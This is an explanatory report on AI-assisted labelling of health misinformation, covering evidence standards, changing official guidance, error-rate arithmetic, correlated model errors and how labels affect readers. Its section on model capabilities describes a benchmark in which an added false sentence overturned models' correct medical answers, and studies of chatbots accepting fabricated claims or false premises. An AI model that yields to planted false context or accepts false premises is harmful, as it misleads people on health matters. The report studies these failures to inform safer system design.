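The trial's results are consistent with the supplement preventing four-fifths of illnesses or multiplying them almost fivefold. They provide no evidence that it does harm and hardly any that it is harmless. If each group had 100,000 people and 3,000 illnesses, the ratio of illness rates would still be 1, but the confidence interval would run only from 0.95 to 1.05, which would be strong evidence against a large effect in either direction. Either trial's abstract might report "no significant difference", and a model that used only that phrase would treat the two results as equivalent.

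No study, however large, can shrink its confidence interval to a single point, so anyone can say of any treatment that research has not completely ruled out some harm.

### A false claim, an unsettled one and one that is true for some patients

A search for evidence that "vaccines cause autism" will find the 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that started the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Papanikou and colleagues describe the paper as fraudulent, and the journal retracted it in 2010. Dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people contradict the claim, as autism and disability groups pointed out in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). In one of them, Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who had the MMR vaccine developed autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who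 had not, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. An increase of more than about 2% would not fit those data. This is evidence against the claim, so a label can call it false.

The claim "Vitamin D keeps colds away" is harder to check. Jolliffe and colleagues pooled the available trials in 2021 and found that vitamin D lowered the odds of a respiratory infection by about 8%, with a confidence interval from 1% to 14%. When they added newer trials in 2025, the estimated reduction fell to 6%, with an interval from 12% to no reduction. A checker that found only the first review might return "supported", and one that found only the second might return "refuted", but both verdicts would be too strong. The reviews also counted illnesses other than colds, so their estimates don't exactly match the claim in the post. A defensible label would be "Trials suggest a small benefit at most, and possibly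 none." A platform could also reasonably leave the post alone, unless the post recommends very high doses or skipping a vaccine.

The third claim is "a daily aspirin prevents heart attacks". Aspirin does lower the risk of another heart attack in people who have already had one. For healthy people the benefit is smaller, and aspirin can cause serious bleeding. In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking it to prevent a first heart attack. For those aged 40 to 59 at raised risk, it left the choice to patients and their doctors.

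Labelling the claim that aspirin prevents heart attacks "true" could encourage a healthy 70-year-old to start taking it, and labelling it "false" could persuade someone who has had a heart attack to stop. The label has to specify which patients it means: "Aspirin helps many people who have already had a heart attack. For healthy people over 60, the risk of bleeding usually outweighs the benefit." Adding advice to ask a doctor before starting or stopping would cover readers who don't know which group they are in.

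### When the trusted source changes

A platform can avoid much of the work of checking medical evidence by having its software label claims according to an official health agency's position. This rule is quick to apply, easy to defend and right for most claims, but it produces wrong labels when the agency is wrong.

Until 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that research had found no link between vaccines and autism. That day it replaced the text with a statement that denying a causal link was "not an evidence-based claim", because research had yet to exclude one for vaccines given in infancy (HealthDay, 2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the change as part of a wider effort by the health department under its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to revisit the scientific consensus on vaccine safety. The next day, the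 American Academy of Pediatrics objected that the site now promoted "false information suggesting vaccines cause autism" (Patient Care Online, 2025). Researchers interviewed for The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* questioned the agency's credibility.

The CDC's new argument depends on confusing missing evidence with evidence against a claim. Studies will never rule out every possible effect, so by the same standard nobody could call any vaccine, food or medicine harmless.

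A checker that used the CDC as its authority would have labelled "vaccines cause autism" as false on 18 November. Two days later, with the same software and rule, it might have cleared that claim and put a warning on a paediatrician's post saying that vaccines do not cause autism, even though the research had not changed. A claim-matching system would have kept applying the old verdict, which was right in this case, but it would have been just as slow to drop a wrong one.

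Checking claims against officials' statements would be no safer. In *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that Kennedy had made false, misleading or baseless claims on several subjects, including what research shows about autism, vaccination and acetaminophen use in pregnancy.

The American government has since built a chatbot with a similar weakness. The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, promising answers only from official government sources. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), published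 the day after the launch, reports that its answers were a mixture of right and wrong. For health, it cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. Kennedy had said on launch day that AI could offer patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's. But a model that may use only those agencies' pages will repeat their errors, even if it reasons well.

The people who run a chatbot can also change what it will answer. The America.gov chatbot at first contradicted President Trump on topics such as the 2020 election, but it soon stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still corrected some of his other claims. The reported change concerned politics, but an operator could restrict answers about vaccines just as quickly.

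Official advice can be wrong even without political pressure. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." Most infection-control specialists then believed that such viruses spread mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. In July, 239 scientists urged health authorities to recognise that the virus also spread through the air. The WHO revised its guidance in stages, and by the end of April 2021 it accepted that the virus could travel through the air in crowded or badly ventilated rooms.

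In April 2020, an automatic checker that relied on the WHO would have labelled posts as false for correctly saying that COVID-19 was airborne. A doctor reviewing those labels would probably have approved them, having learned the WHO's theory of transmission in training. Experts also led the challenge to that theory, but many of them studied how particles move through air and did not treat patients. Whether expert review would have caught the error therefore depends on which experts the platform had asked.

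Experts can fall behind in quieter areas of medicine too. In 2016 the Preventive Services Task Force recommended aspirin for many people in their fifties who had never had a heart attack. A doctor who missed the 2022 revision might still approve a label based on the old advice. Professional fact-checkers have the same difficulty. Papanikou and colleagues cite a WHO survey in which most fact-checking organisations said that keeping up with rapidly changing science was part of their main challenge during the pandemic.

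A platform can depend less on any one source if its software saves a dated copy of every page used to reach a verdict, compares the advice of several independent bodies, and reopens the verdict when one of those pages changes. In November 2025, such a system would have detected that the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics directly contradicted each other, and could have passed the question to a person. It would have been less useful in March 2020, when the main health agencies largely agreed. A more careful label, such as "The WHO currently advises that the virus spreads mainly through droplets", would have done less damage then. It was accurate at the time, and readers could tell that the advice might change.

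### What current models can do

AI systems can now diagnose difficult cases far more accurately than generalist doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents work like a panel of physicians, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

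Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. A platform could therefore get much of this ability without Microsoft's panel of agents. Сизов also notes that the comparison did not include the specialists and medical teams who normally handle such cases.

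These results are relevant to parts of labelling because a system that can diagnose rare diseases has enough medical knowledge to interpret most health posts. It can also identify what further information it needs and revise its diagnosis as results arrive. Searching for studies and comparing them with a claim require similar skills. It has become hard to justify requiring a doctor to approve every label on the grounds that doctors have more medical knowledge than software.

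But each simulated case has a known diagnosis and reliable test results, whereas a system labelling social media has to work with posts and web pages that may be false. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how false information affects models' accuracy. It asked 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions twice, first as written and then with an added sentence that falsely supported a wrong answer. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

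Medical knowledge gave the models little protection against a false sentence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, scored highest on the original questions, at 83.5%, but fell to 29.9% after the false sentence was added. It changed 65.0% of the answers it had originally got right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started at 81.3% and changed 36.1% of its correct answers. Across all the models, falsehoods attributed to a guideline or another authority overturned 69.5% of correct answers. Invented exceptions, such as a made-up reason why a patient must not take a drug, overturned 64.1%. Claims like the one about aspirin depend on real exceptions, so a checker must be able to tell real exceptions from invented ones.

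The results were more encouraging in the second part of the experiment, where Zhou and colleagues gave the models a true statement supporting the right answer, along with false statements supporting each wrong one. Average accuracy returned to 70.5%, and the stronger commercial models changed fewer than 10% of their correct answers. This is a good reason for a labelling system to retrieve several independent sources before reaching a verdict.

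The experiment may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Clinicians and other reviewers examined a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still correct after the added sentence in 84.3% of cases, so some apparent failures may be faults in the test. The experiment also presented the falsehood as background information, whereas a fact-checking model is instructed to treat the post as possibly false. But it has no such instruction about its search results, and a false search result is close to what Zhou and colleagues simulated. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

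Other tests asked models to judge false claims more directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in a January 2026 study in *The Lancet*, the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims as true and the worst accepted more than half, though companies had since updated many of the models. According to HealthDay (2026), the *BMJ Open* study found that nearly half of chatbots' answers were flawed or incomplete and classed 19.6% as highly problematic.

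Models can also accept false premises, as Sambara and colleagues found with patients' questions. Making models check every assumption could prevent this, but *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking makes answers to general questions worse. In a labelling system, an unnecessary correction from such checking would be a wrong label.

Posts also leave out facts that a doctor would ask about. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British study of 1,298 adults in which chatbots identified 95% of conditions when researchers entered the full medical scenario. When participants described the same scenarios in their own words, the figure was 34%, partly because they often left out details needed for the diagnosis. A chatbot can ask for missing details, but a labelling system usually has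 only the post, which may not mention the kidney disease that makes a popular remedy dangerous.

A model may also identify a condition correctly but misjudge how urgent it is. In a study covered by OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were, although they handled textbook emergencies correctly. One did not tell a hypothetical patient with a life-threatening diabetes complication to go to hospital. Urgency also affects labels. If a post tells people with diabetes to replace insulin with cinnamon, the label "this claim lacks evidence" would be accurate but dangerously weak. The label should tell readers not to stop their insulin.

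A test with one correct answer per question also does not measure whether a model recognises unsettled evidence. A model could answer every question in *MedMisBench* correctly and still label the vitamin D claim "false".

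## Measuring how often the system is wrong before it goes live

Before a platform lets software publish health labels on its own, it needs to know how many of them will be wrong. Tests of medical knowledge alone cannot predict the number of errors, because it also depends on how rare false claims are among the posts the software processes.

### Why rare false claims lead to many wrong labels

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 health posts a day and 2% of them contain a false claim. (These figures are illustrative, as are the error rates that follow.) There are then 20,000 false posts among 980,000 others. With 90% sensitivity, the system labels 18,000 of the false posts and misses 2,000. With 95% specificity, it wrongly labels 5% of the other posts, which is 49,000. Readers see 67,000 labels that day, and most of them are wrong:

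precision = 18,000 ÷ (18,000 + 49,000) ≈ 27%

Better sensitivity would hardly help, because precision would rise only to 29% even if the system caught every false post. Specificity matters much more because it applies to the posts that aren't false, which are 49 times as numerous.

| Specificity | Correct labels per day | Wrong labels per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
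| 99% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 99.9% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |

For no more than 1% of its labels to be wrong, a platform could apply only about 180 wrong labels a day, which would require a specificity of about 99.98%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often labels are wrong. The system in the first row classifies 94.9% of posts correctly, but a program that never labelled anything would classify 98% correctly.

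The same calculation works for any inputs:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

A platform can raise precision without improving the software by checking only posts that users have reported. Suppose users report 50,000 of the million posts, and 20% of those contain a false claim. With the original 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the system would label 9,000 posts correctly and 2,000 wrongly, for a precision of about 82%. However, it would never check the other 10,000 false posts, so its sensitivity across the whole platform would fall to 45%. Specificity might also fall, because people tend to report posts that look false, and the software is more likely to mislabel true posts that look false. If specificity on reported posts were 85%, precision would be 60%.

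Real base rates vary so much that each platform has to measure its own. About 40% of the TikTok videos that Balloli and colleagues found by searching for pregnancy questions contained something inaccurate. At that base rate, even the system with 95% specificity would have a precision of 92%.

### What recent scores would mean on a live platform

Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models*, trained BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, on two collections of English COVID-19 posts. It classified 98% of test posts from the same collections correctly, with 99% sensitivity and 98% precision. About half the test posts were false, so these scores imply a specificity of about 98%. If 2% of a million posts were false, the same model would wrongly label nearly 20,000 of the 980,000 accurate posts as misinformation, and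 only about half its misinformation labels would be correct.

Dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026) report a harder test in *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*. They drew 950 messages at random from vaccine discussions in large public WhatsApp groups in Brazil. Four medical professionals judged each message and, by majority vote, labelled 30% as misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, given eight worked examples in its instructions, caught 93.5% of the misinformation but also wrongly flagged about 26% of the other messages (a specificity of 73.9%). Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were misinformation, was 61%, and would fall to about 7% if only 2% of messages were misinformation.

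Some of those errors may come from how the messages were labelled. The four professionals split evenly on 84 messages, and the researchers counted all of these as not misinformation. If GPT-5.1 labelled all 84 as misinformation, excluding them would raise its specificity to about 85%, but its precision at a 2% base rate would still be only about 11%. The test also required a yes or no answer without a search for evidence, so a system that can search or abstain should do better.

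The third test in the table uses the Reddit cancer posts from Pessianzadeh and colleagues' study. A post counted as misinformation only if the models GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash both labelled it that way.

| Test | Who supplied the correct answers | Share of test posts that were false | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision if 2% of posts were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues, COVID-19 posts | Mainly fact-checking sites for false posts, official and news accounts for true ones | About 50% | 99% | About 98% | About 50% |
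| dos Santos and colleagues, vaccine messages | Four medical professionals | 30% | 93.5% | 73.9% | About 7% |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues, cancer posts | Two cancer specialists, with a third oncologist settling disagreements | 40% | 97% | 84% | About 11% |

The last column assumes that a system errs as often on ordinary posts as on test posts, but the Reddit study gives reason to doubt this. With a specificity of 84%, the two models would have labelled about 20,000 of the 133,813 forum posts as misinformation, but they agreed that only 1,730 were. Even if all of those labels were wrong, the models' specificity on the full collection was nearly 99%.

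The researchers' choice of test posts explains the gap. Half were posts that four models had already classed as misinformation, so any harmless posts in that half were ones those models had mislabelled. This made the test posts far harder to label than ordinary forum posts. Specialists did not check the 1,730 posts, so the two models' precision on the full collection remains unknown. Newer models may well score higher on all three tests, but a platform would still have to test them on its own posts.

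### Why test scores are usually too high

More often, a published score makes a detector look better than it would be in use, partly because the test covers an old topic. *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models* used two collections from the pandemic. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) reports similar scores for another detector on the same two collections, with 98% and 99% accuracy. That detector's accuracy was 80% on posts about monkeypox. The paper suggests that COVID-19 rumours repeat familiar templates, whereas the monkeypox posts mix partial truths with emotive language. It cautions that the top scores do not guarantee similar results elsewhere.

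*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) points out that misinformation changes much faster than moderators can label examples of it. The study found that detectors do not yet work well on material that differs from their training data, and it recommends testing separately for changes in time, event, topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation.

A detector can also score well by learning where posts came from. If the false examples come from fact-checking sites and the true ones from health agencies, it may simply learn to recognise an agency's formal style. It may then miss false claims written in that style and wrongly flag a doctor's casually written post. The date of a post can also predict its verdict. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) describes a simple program trained on the first three digits of each tweet's identification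 number, which indicate roughly when it was posted. In two widely used collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16, the program could predict many of the verdicts from those digits alone.

Copies of the same post cause another problem. People repost rumours with small changes, and if one version is in the training data and another in the test, the model only has to remember the answer. Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, found duplicates in 18 of 20 social media collections. On Twitter16, a model's F1 score fell from 62.6 to 43.0 when they removed exact and near copies of the test posts from the training data. The effect was much smaller on larger collections, such as a drop from 84.7 to 83.8 on one set of rumours about breaking news. A platform can check this quickly for any detector it is thinking of using. (Recognising copies is exactly what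 claim matching should do, but it says nothing about how a system will handle a new claim.)

Most tests also cover a single language, and a platform that operates in dozens may have only one weak study for some of them. For *COVID‐19 Persian Misinformation Detection on Instagram*, Shayegan, Moradi Pirbalouti and Saraee (2025) had a doctor, a public health expert and a virologist label 27,000 Persian comments. They report 97% accuracy for their best model. But the paper also includes a table of correct and incorrect classifications, and however one reads its columns, the model classified no more than about 76% of the test comments correctly. Anyone buying a detector should ask for these raw counts and recalculate the accuracy.

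### A silent trial on live posts

The surest way to estimate the error rate is a *silent trial*, in which the system assesses and labels the platform's live posts, and the platform stores the results without showing them to readers. Medical experts then judge a random sample of the posts. They must not know what the system decided, because automation bias would make it look more accurate than it is.

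Experts can use their time more efficiently by checking two samples, one of posts the system would have labelled and one of posts it would have left alone, shuffled together before they see them. The first sample is used to estimate precision, and the second to estimate how many false claims the system misses. Sampling evenly from all posts would waste most of the experts' time, since only about 20 in every 1,000 would contain a false claim.

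Suppose the experts agree with all of the first 300 labels they check. The true error rate may still be above zero. But if 1% of all labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so an error rate of 1% or more is unlikely. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation, known as the rule of three. If a random sample of *n* labels contains no errors, then with 95% confidence:

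true error rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

If experts check 300 of the system's labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is no higher than about 1%. A single error among those 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the experts would have to check 3,000 labels and find no errors.

A large company can afford to have experts label these samples, though the expense is not trivial. Joseph and colleagues' experts needed about 20 minutes per claim, so 3,000 labels would take one expert about 1,000 hours. Experts also disagree about some claims, which limits how low the measured error rate can go, even for an excellent system.

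Missed posts are harder to count. In the example with 95% specificity, the system leaves 933,000 posts unlabelled each day, and 2,000 of them are false. If experts checked a sample of 1,000 unlabelled posts, they would find about two false ones. If they found exactly two, the number missed each day could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 6,700, and sensitivity anywhere from 73% to 99%. A platform can therefore learn whether its labels are right long before it learns how many false claims it misses. It could test the system on posts that fact-checkers have already rated false, but those are likely to be easier to find.

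The platform also has to decide whether every label should count equally when it measures the error rate. One wrong label on a video with a million views reaches more people than a thousand wrong labels on posts that hardly anyone sees. If the platform sampled labels in proportion to their posts' views, the error rate in the sample would estimate how often the labels people see are wrong.

### Languages, topics and communities

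A low average error rate can hide a group of users for whom the system works badly. Suppose 90% of labels are on English posts and 1% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are on Portuguese posts and 20% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 2.9%, which looks tolerable despite the high rate in Portuguese. A random sample of 300 labels would include only about 30 Portuguese ones. Even if all 30 were right, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the Portuguese error rate at 10%. Each language therefore needs its own sample, and the platform could keep automatic labelling switched off in any language without one.

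Each topic also needs its own results. When Balloli and colleagues tested software that screens text for harmful content, OpenAI's filter classed the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. A mistake like that would barely change an overall score, but it could affect many posts in a pregnancy forum.

Base rates differ between communities, even when they discuss similar subjects. In Pessianzadeh and colleagues' study, the two models agreed on misinformation in 2.18% of posts in a lung cancer forum but only 0.45% in a colonoscopy forum. If those were the true base rates, a system with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a precision of about 67% in the lung cancer forum. In the colonoscopy forum its precision would be about 29%, so most of its misinformation labels there would be wrong.

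### Confidence scores

A platform that publishes only the system's most confident verdicts needs confidence scores that are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the verdicts given 95% confidence, about 95% are right. To test calibration, researchers group verdicts by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If 1,000 verdicts are given 95% confidence and only 800 are right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

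Balloli and colleagues found that the models they tested were generally well calibrated on claims from the pregnancy videos, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's medical model MedGemma were the best calibrated. Wojtczak and colleagues tested older models on questions about a poster's intent and found a correlation of only 0.33 between confidence and accuracy. Intent matters for jokes and quotations, so a high confidence score on those posts may be little evidence that the label is correct.

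Even a well-calibrated score can become badly wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose a model learned from a collection in which half the posts were false, and gives a post a 90% chance of being false. That means odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where only 2% of posts are false, the starting odds are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence gives:

odds = 9 × (2 ÷ 98) ≈ 0.18, or a probability of about 16%

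A platform should therefore recalibrate the scores on the results of its silent trial before it chooses a threshold for publishing.

### Testing again after a change

Test results apply only to the version and period tested. Pessianzadeh and colleagues warn that companies may update their models in ways that change the verdicts, and Malek and colleagues expect detectors to need retraining as new falsehoods appear. Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as a new model. On the Reddit test posts, adding two examples of each class to the instructions for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, raised its sensitivity from 84% to 96% but cut its specificity from 74% to 47%. Testing only the first version would have led to a badly low estimate of the number of wrong labels.

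A newer model is not always more accurate at this task. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5.1 on the WhatsApp messages. After any change to the system, a platform can rerun it on a fixed set of posts within minutes to see which verdicts differ. The platform also needs a fresh random sample, because the fixed set contains no posts about a disease that broke out last week.

### When the same mistake repeats

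Two labelling systems with the same error rate can do different kinds of damage. Suppose 5,000 posts repeat 50 different claims, 100 posts for each, and 2% of the verdicts are wrong. If tired reviewers make these 100 errors at random, each claim gets about two wrong labels. Readers who see a claim several times will mostly see the right verdict, and the inconsistency may alert someone to the wrong ones. A model may instead make all 100 errors on one claim that it consistently misclassifies. Everyone who posts that claim then gets the same wrong label, and there is no correct one for comparison.

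Many people sometimes make the same mistake, as happened early on with airborne COVID-19. But a platform can ask specialists from other fields, whereas every copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge.

The obvious remedy is to require a second model to agree before a label appears. How much that helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, and it works equally well for wrongly labelling the same true one. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then:

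shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each model wrongly labels 1% of the 980,000 posts without a false claim. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 98 posts a day. With a correlation of 0.3, both would be wrong about roughly 3,000. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about that size among 15 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). A second model would still remove more than two-thirds of the 9,800 wrong labels, a worthwhile reduction but well short of the 99% expected if the errors were unrelated.

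Choosing models from different developers helped little. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

More accurate models may also make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found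 the same trend with a different measure.

Adding more models does not necessarily make a system more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that a majority vote among them was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models had the right answer, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

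Medical posts show the same pattern. In the Reddit study, four models from three developers unanimously classed 200 posts as misinformation, but specialists confirmed at most 161 of them, so the models were wrong or the case was unclear about one time in five. Among the WhatsApp messages, 18 of 20 models misjudged a furious post that blamed a politician for deaths over a refusal to buy vaccines, which the medical professionals did not consider misinformation. dos Santos and colleagues think the models probably associate inflammatory language with false content, which could lead to angry posts being mislabelled in any language.

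Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without experts. Software gives two models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. A platform could do this with thousands of medical claims before a silent trial. But the check misses any mistaken belief that both models hold consistently, because both then accept the false statement and reject the true one.

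A random sample of posts can also miss errors that the system repeats. Suppose the system always gets one claim wrong, and that claim accounts for one label in 1,000. A sample of 300 labels has about a 74% chance of missing it. With 67,000 labels a day, as in the first example, the system would publish that wrong label about 67 times a day. To catch such errors, a platform can group the labels by claim and have an expert check at least one label for every common claim, in addition to the random sample.

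## How correct and incorrect labels change what readers believe

In experiments, readers mostly believe labels, whether the labels are right or wrong. This makes correct labels useful, but it also means that wrong ones can do harm.

### The benefit of a correct label

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for labels. It combined 21 experiments involving a total of 14,133 Americans, who each saw between 12 and 36 true and false headlines. About half, chosen at random, saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no warnings. In ten experiments people rated the headlines' accuracy, and in the other 11 they said whether they would share them. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions,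 so if 40 of every 100 people would have believed a false headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one.

Martel and Rand found that warnings from fact-checkers reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% even among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most. They tested this because some researchers had suspected that such people would ignore the warnings or even react against them. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a summary by the research group behind the study, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives several possible reasons why the warnings still had an effect. Some people may dislike how fact-checkers choose their targets but trust their competence, and a warning may also prompt people to look harder at a headline they would have skimmed.

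Labels may have less effect in a busy feed than in a survey that asks people to judge one headline at a time. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated feed of posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump. Labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. Meta's own figures look much better. At least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a post decided not to when they saw a fact-checker's warning, according to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024). But that figure has no comparison group, and some of those users might have changed their minds at any pop-up asking them to confirm.

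### When the fact-checker is an AI that makes mistakes

The labels in Martel and Rand's experiments were correct. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested fact-checks from ChatGPT, which were often wrong or uncertain. Its 2,159 participants matched the US population on gender, age, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, people saw the headlines with no fact-check, with ChatGPT's fact-check under each one, with a button to reveal it, or with a fact-check written by a person.

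ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labelling three as true and four as false, and giving uncertain answers on the other 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Discernment fell by 4.5 percentage points among people who saw all of ChatGPT's fact-checks, though this drop could be due to chance. It barely changed among people who could click a button to see the fact-checks. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points.

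ChatGPT's average effect was close to zero, but it changed how people responded to particular headlines. When it called a true headline false, the share of people who believed that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by about 9 points and willingness to share it by about 10. The first result rests on four headlines and the second on only two. ChatGPT also had a good effect, making people 11 points more willing to share the true headlines it had confirmed.

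The human fact-checks differed from ChatGPT's in more than their source, so the gap in results does not show that people prefer human judgement. The human fact-checks were right about all 40 headlines, whereas ChatGPT was right about 21. They also commented on each publisher's reputation, and the researchers collected the human results a year later. Most of the 18-point gain came from greater belief in true headlines, while belief in false ones barely changed. A platform that only attaches warnings would miss that part of the gain, because it never confirms that a post is true.

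GPT-3.5 is long out of date. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used GPT-5.1 with web search, again on political headlines. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each with a chatbot and then rated it again. The researchers gave some chatbots left-leaning sources and instructions and others right-leaning ones, but people mostly accepted fact-checks from either side. Between 80% and 91% of the verdicts were right, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

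| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the newer model was right, it helped people judge both true and false headlines, unlike ChatGPT in 2023. But when it wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell slightly more than when the model correctly called a false headline false. One likely reason is that trust in true headlines started higher and had further to fall. "Unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's uncertainty had raised belief in them. The experiments are limited because nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in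 between, and because the wrong verdicts were the model's own mistakes, which may have involved unusually doubtful headlines.

Recent evidence also suggests that AI fact-checks have become persuasive. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tested fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that answer users' questions on X, on 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks shifted beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier research. However, the chatbots contradicted each other on 13.6% of the real X posts that both had rated, with one calling the claim true and the other calling it false, so anyone who relied on the wrong one would have been misled.

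### Why readers do not notice wrong labels

Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, ran three experiments with 1,313 people and found that participants relied on labels even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo argue that this habit is sensible when labels are reliable but misleads people when they are not. People are used to human-written labels that were mostly correct, so they trust new ones without checking. If a platform replaced careful human labels with less accurate automatic ones, readers would probably keep trusting the labels for a while.

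Giving reasons might help readers to catch mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who received a bare hint from an AI were as likely to move from a true belief to a false one as the other way round. A one-word verdict on a post is much like such a hint. True claims had an advantage only when people could discuss them with the AI. But *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites research in which an AI's misleading explanations were more persuasive than its accurate ones. A fluent explanation based on a misread trial could therefore do more harm than the word "false" alone.

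### Posts without a label

When some false posts carry warnings, readers may assume that posts without one have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with 5,271 people in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Some participants saw a "disputed" tag on half the false headlines, and the others saw no tags. Everyone rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, later rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Participants who saw no tags gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. Those who saw tags rated the tagged false headlines lower, at 0.187, and the untagged ones slightly higher, at 0.229.

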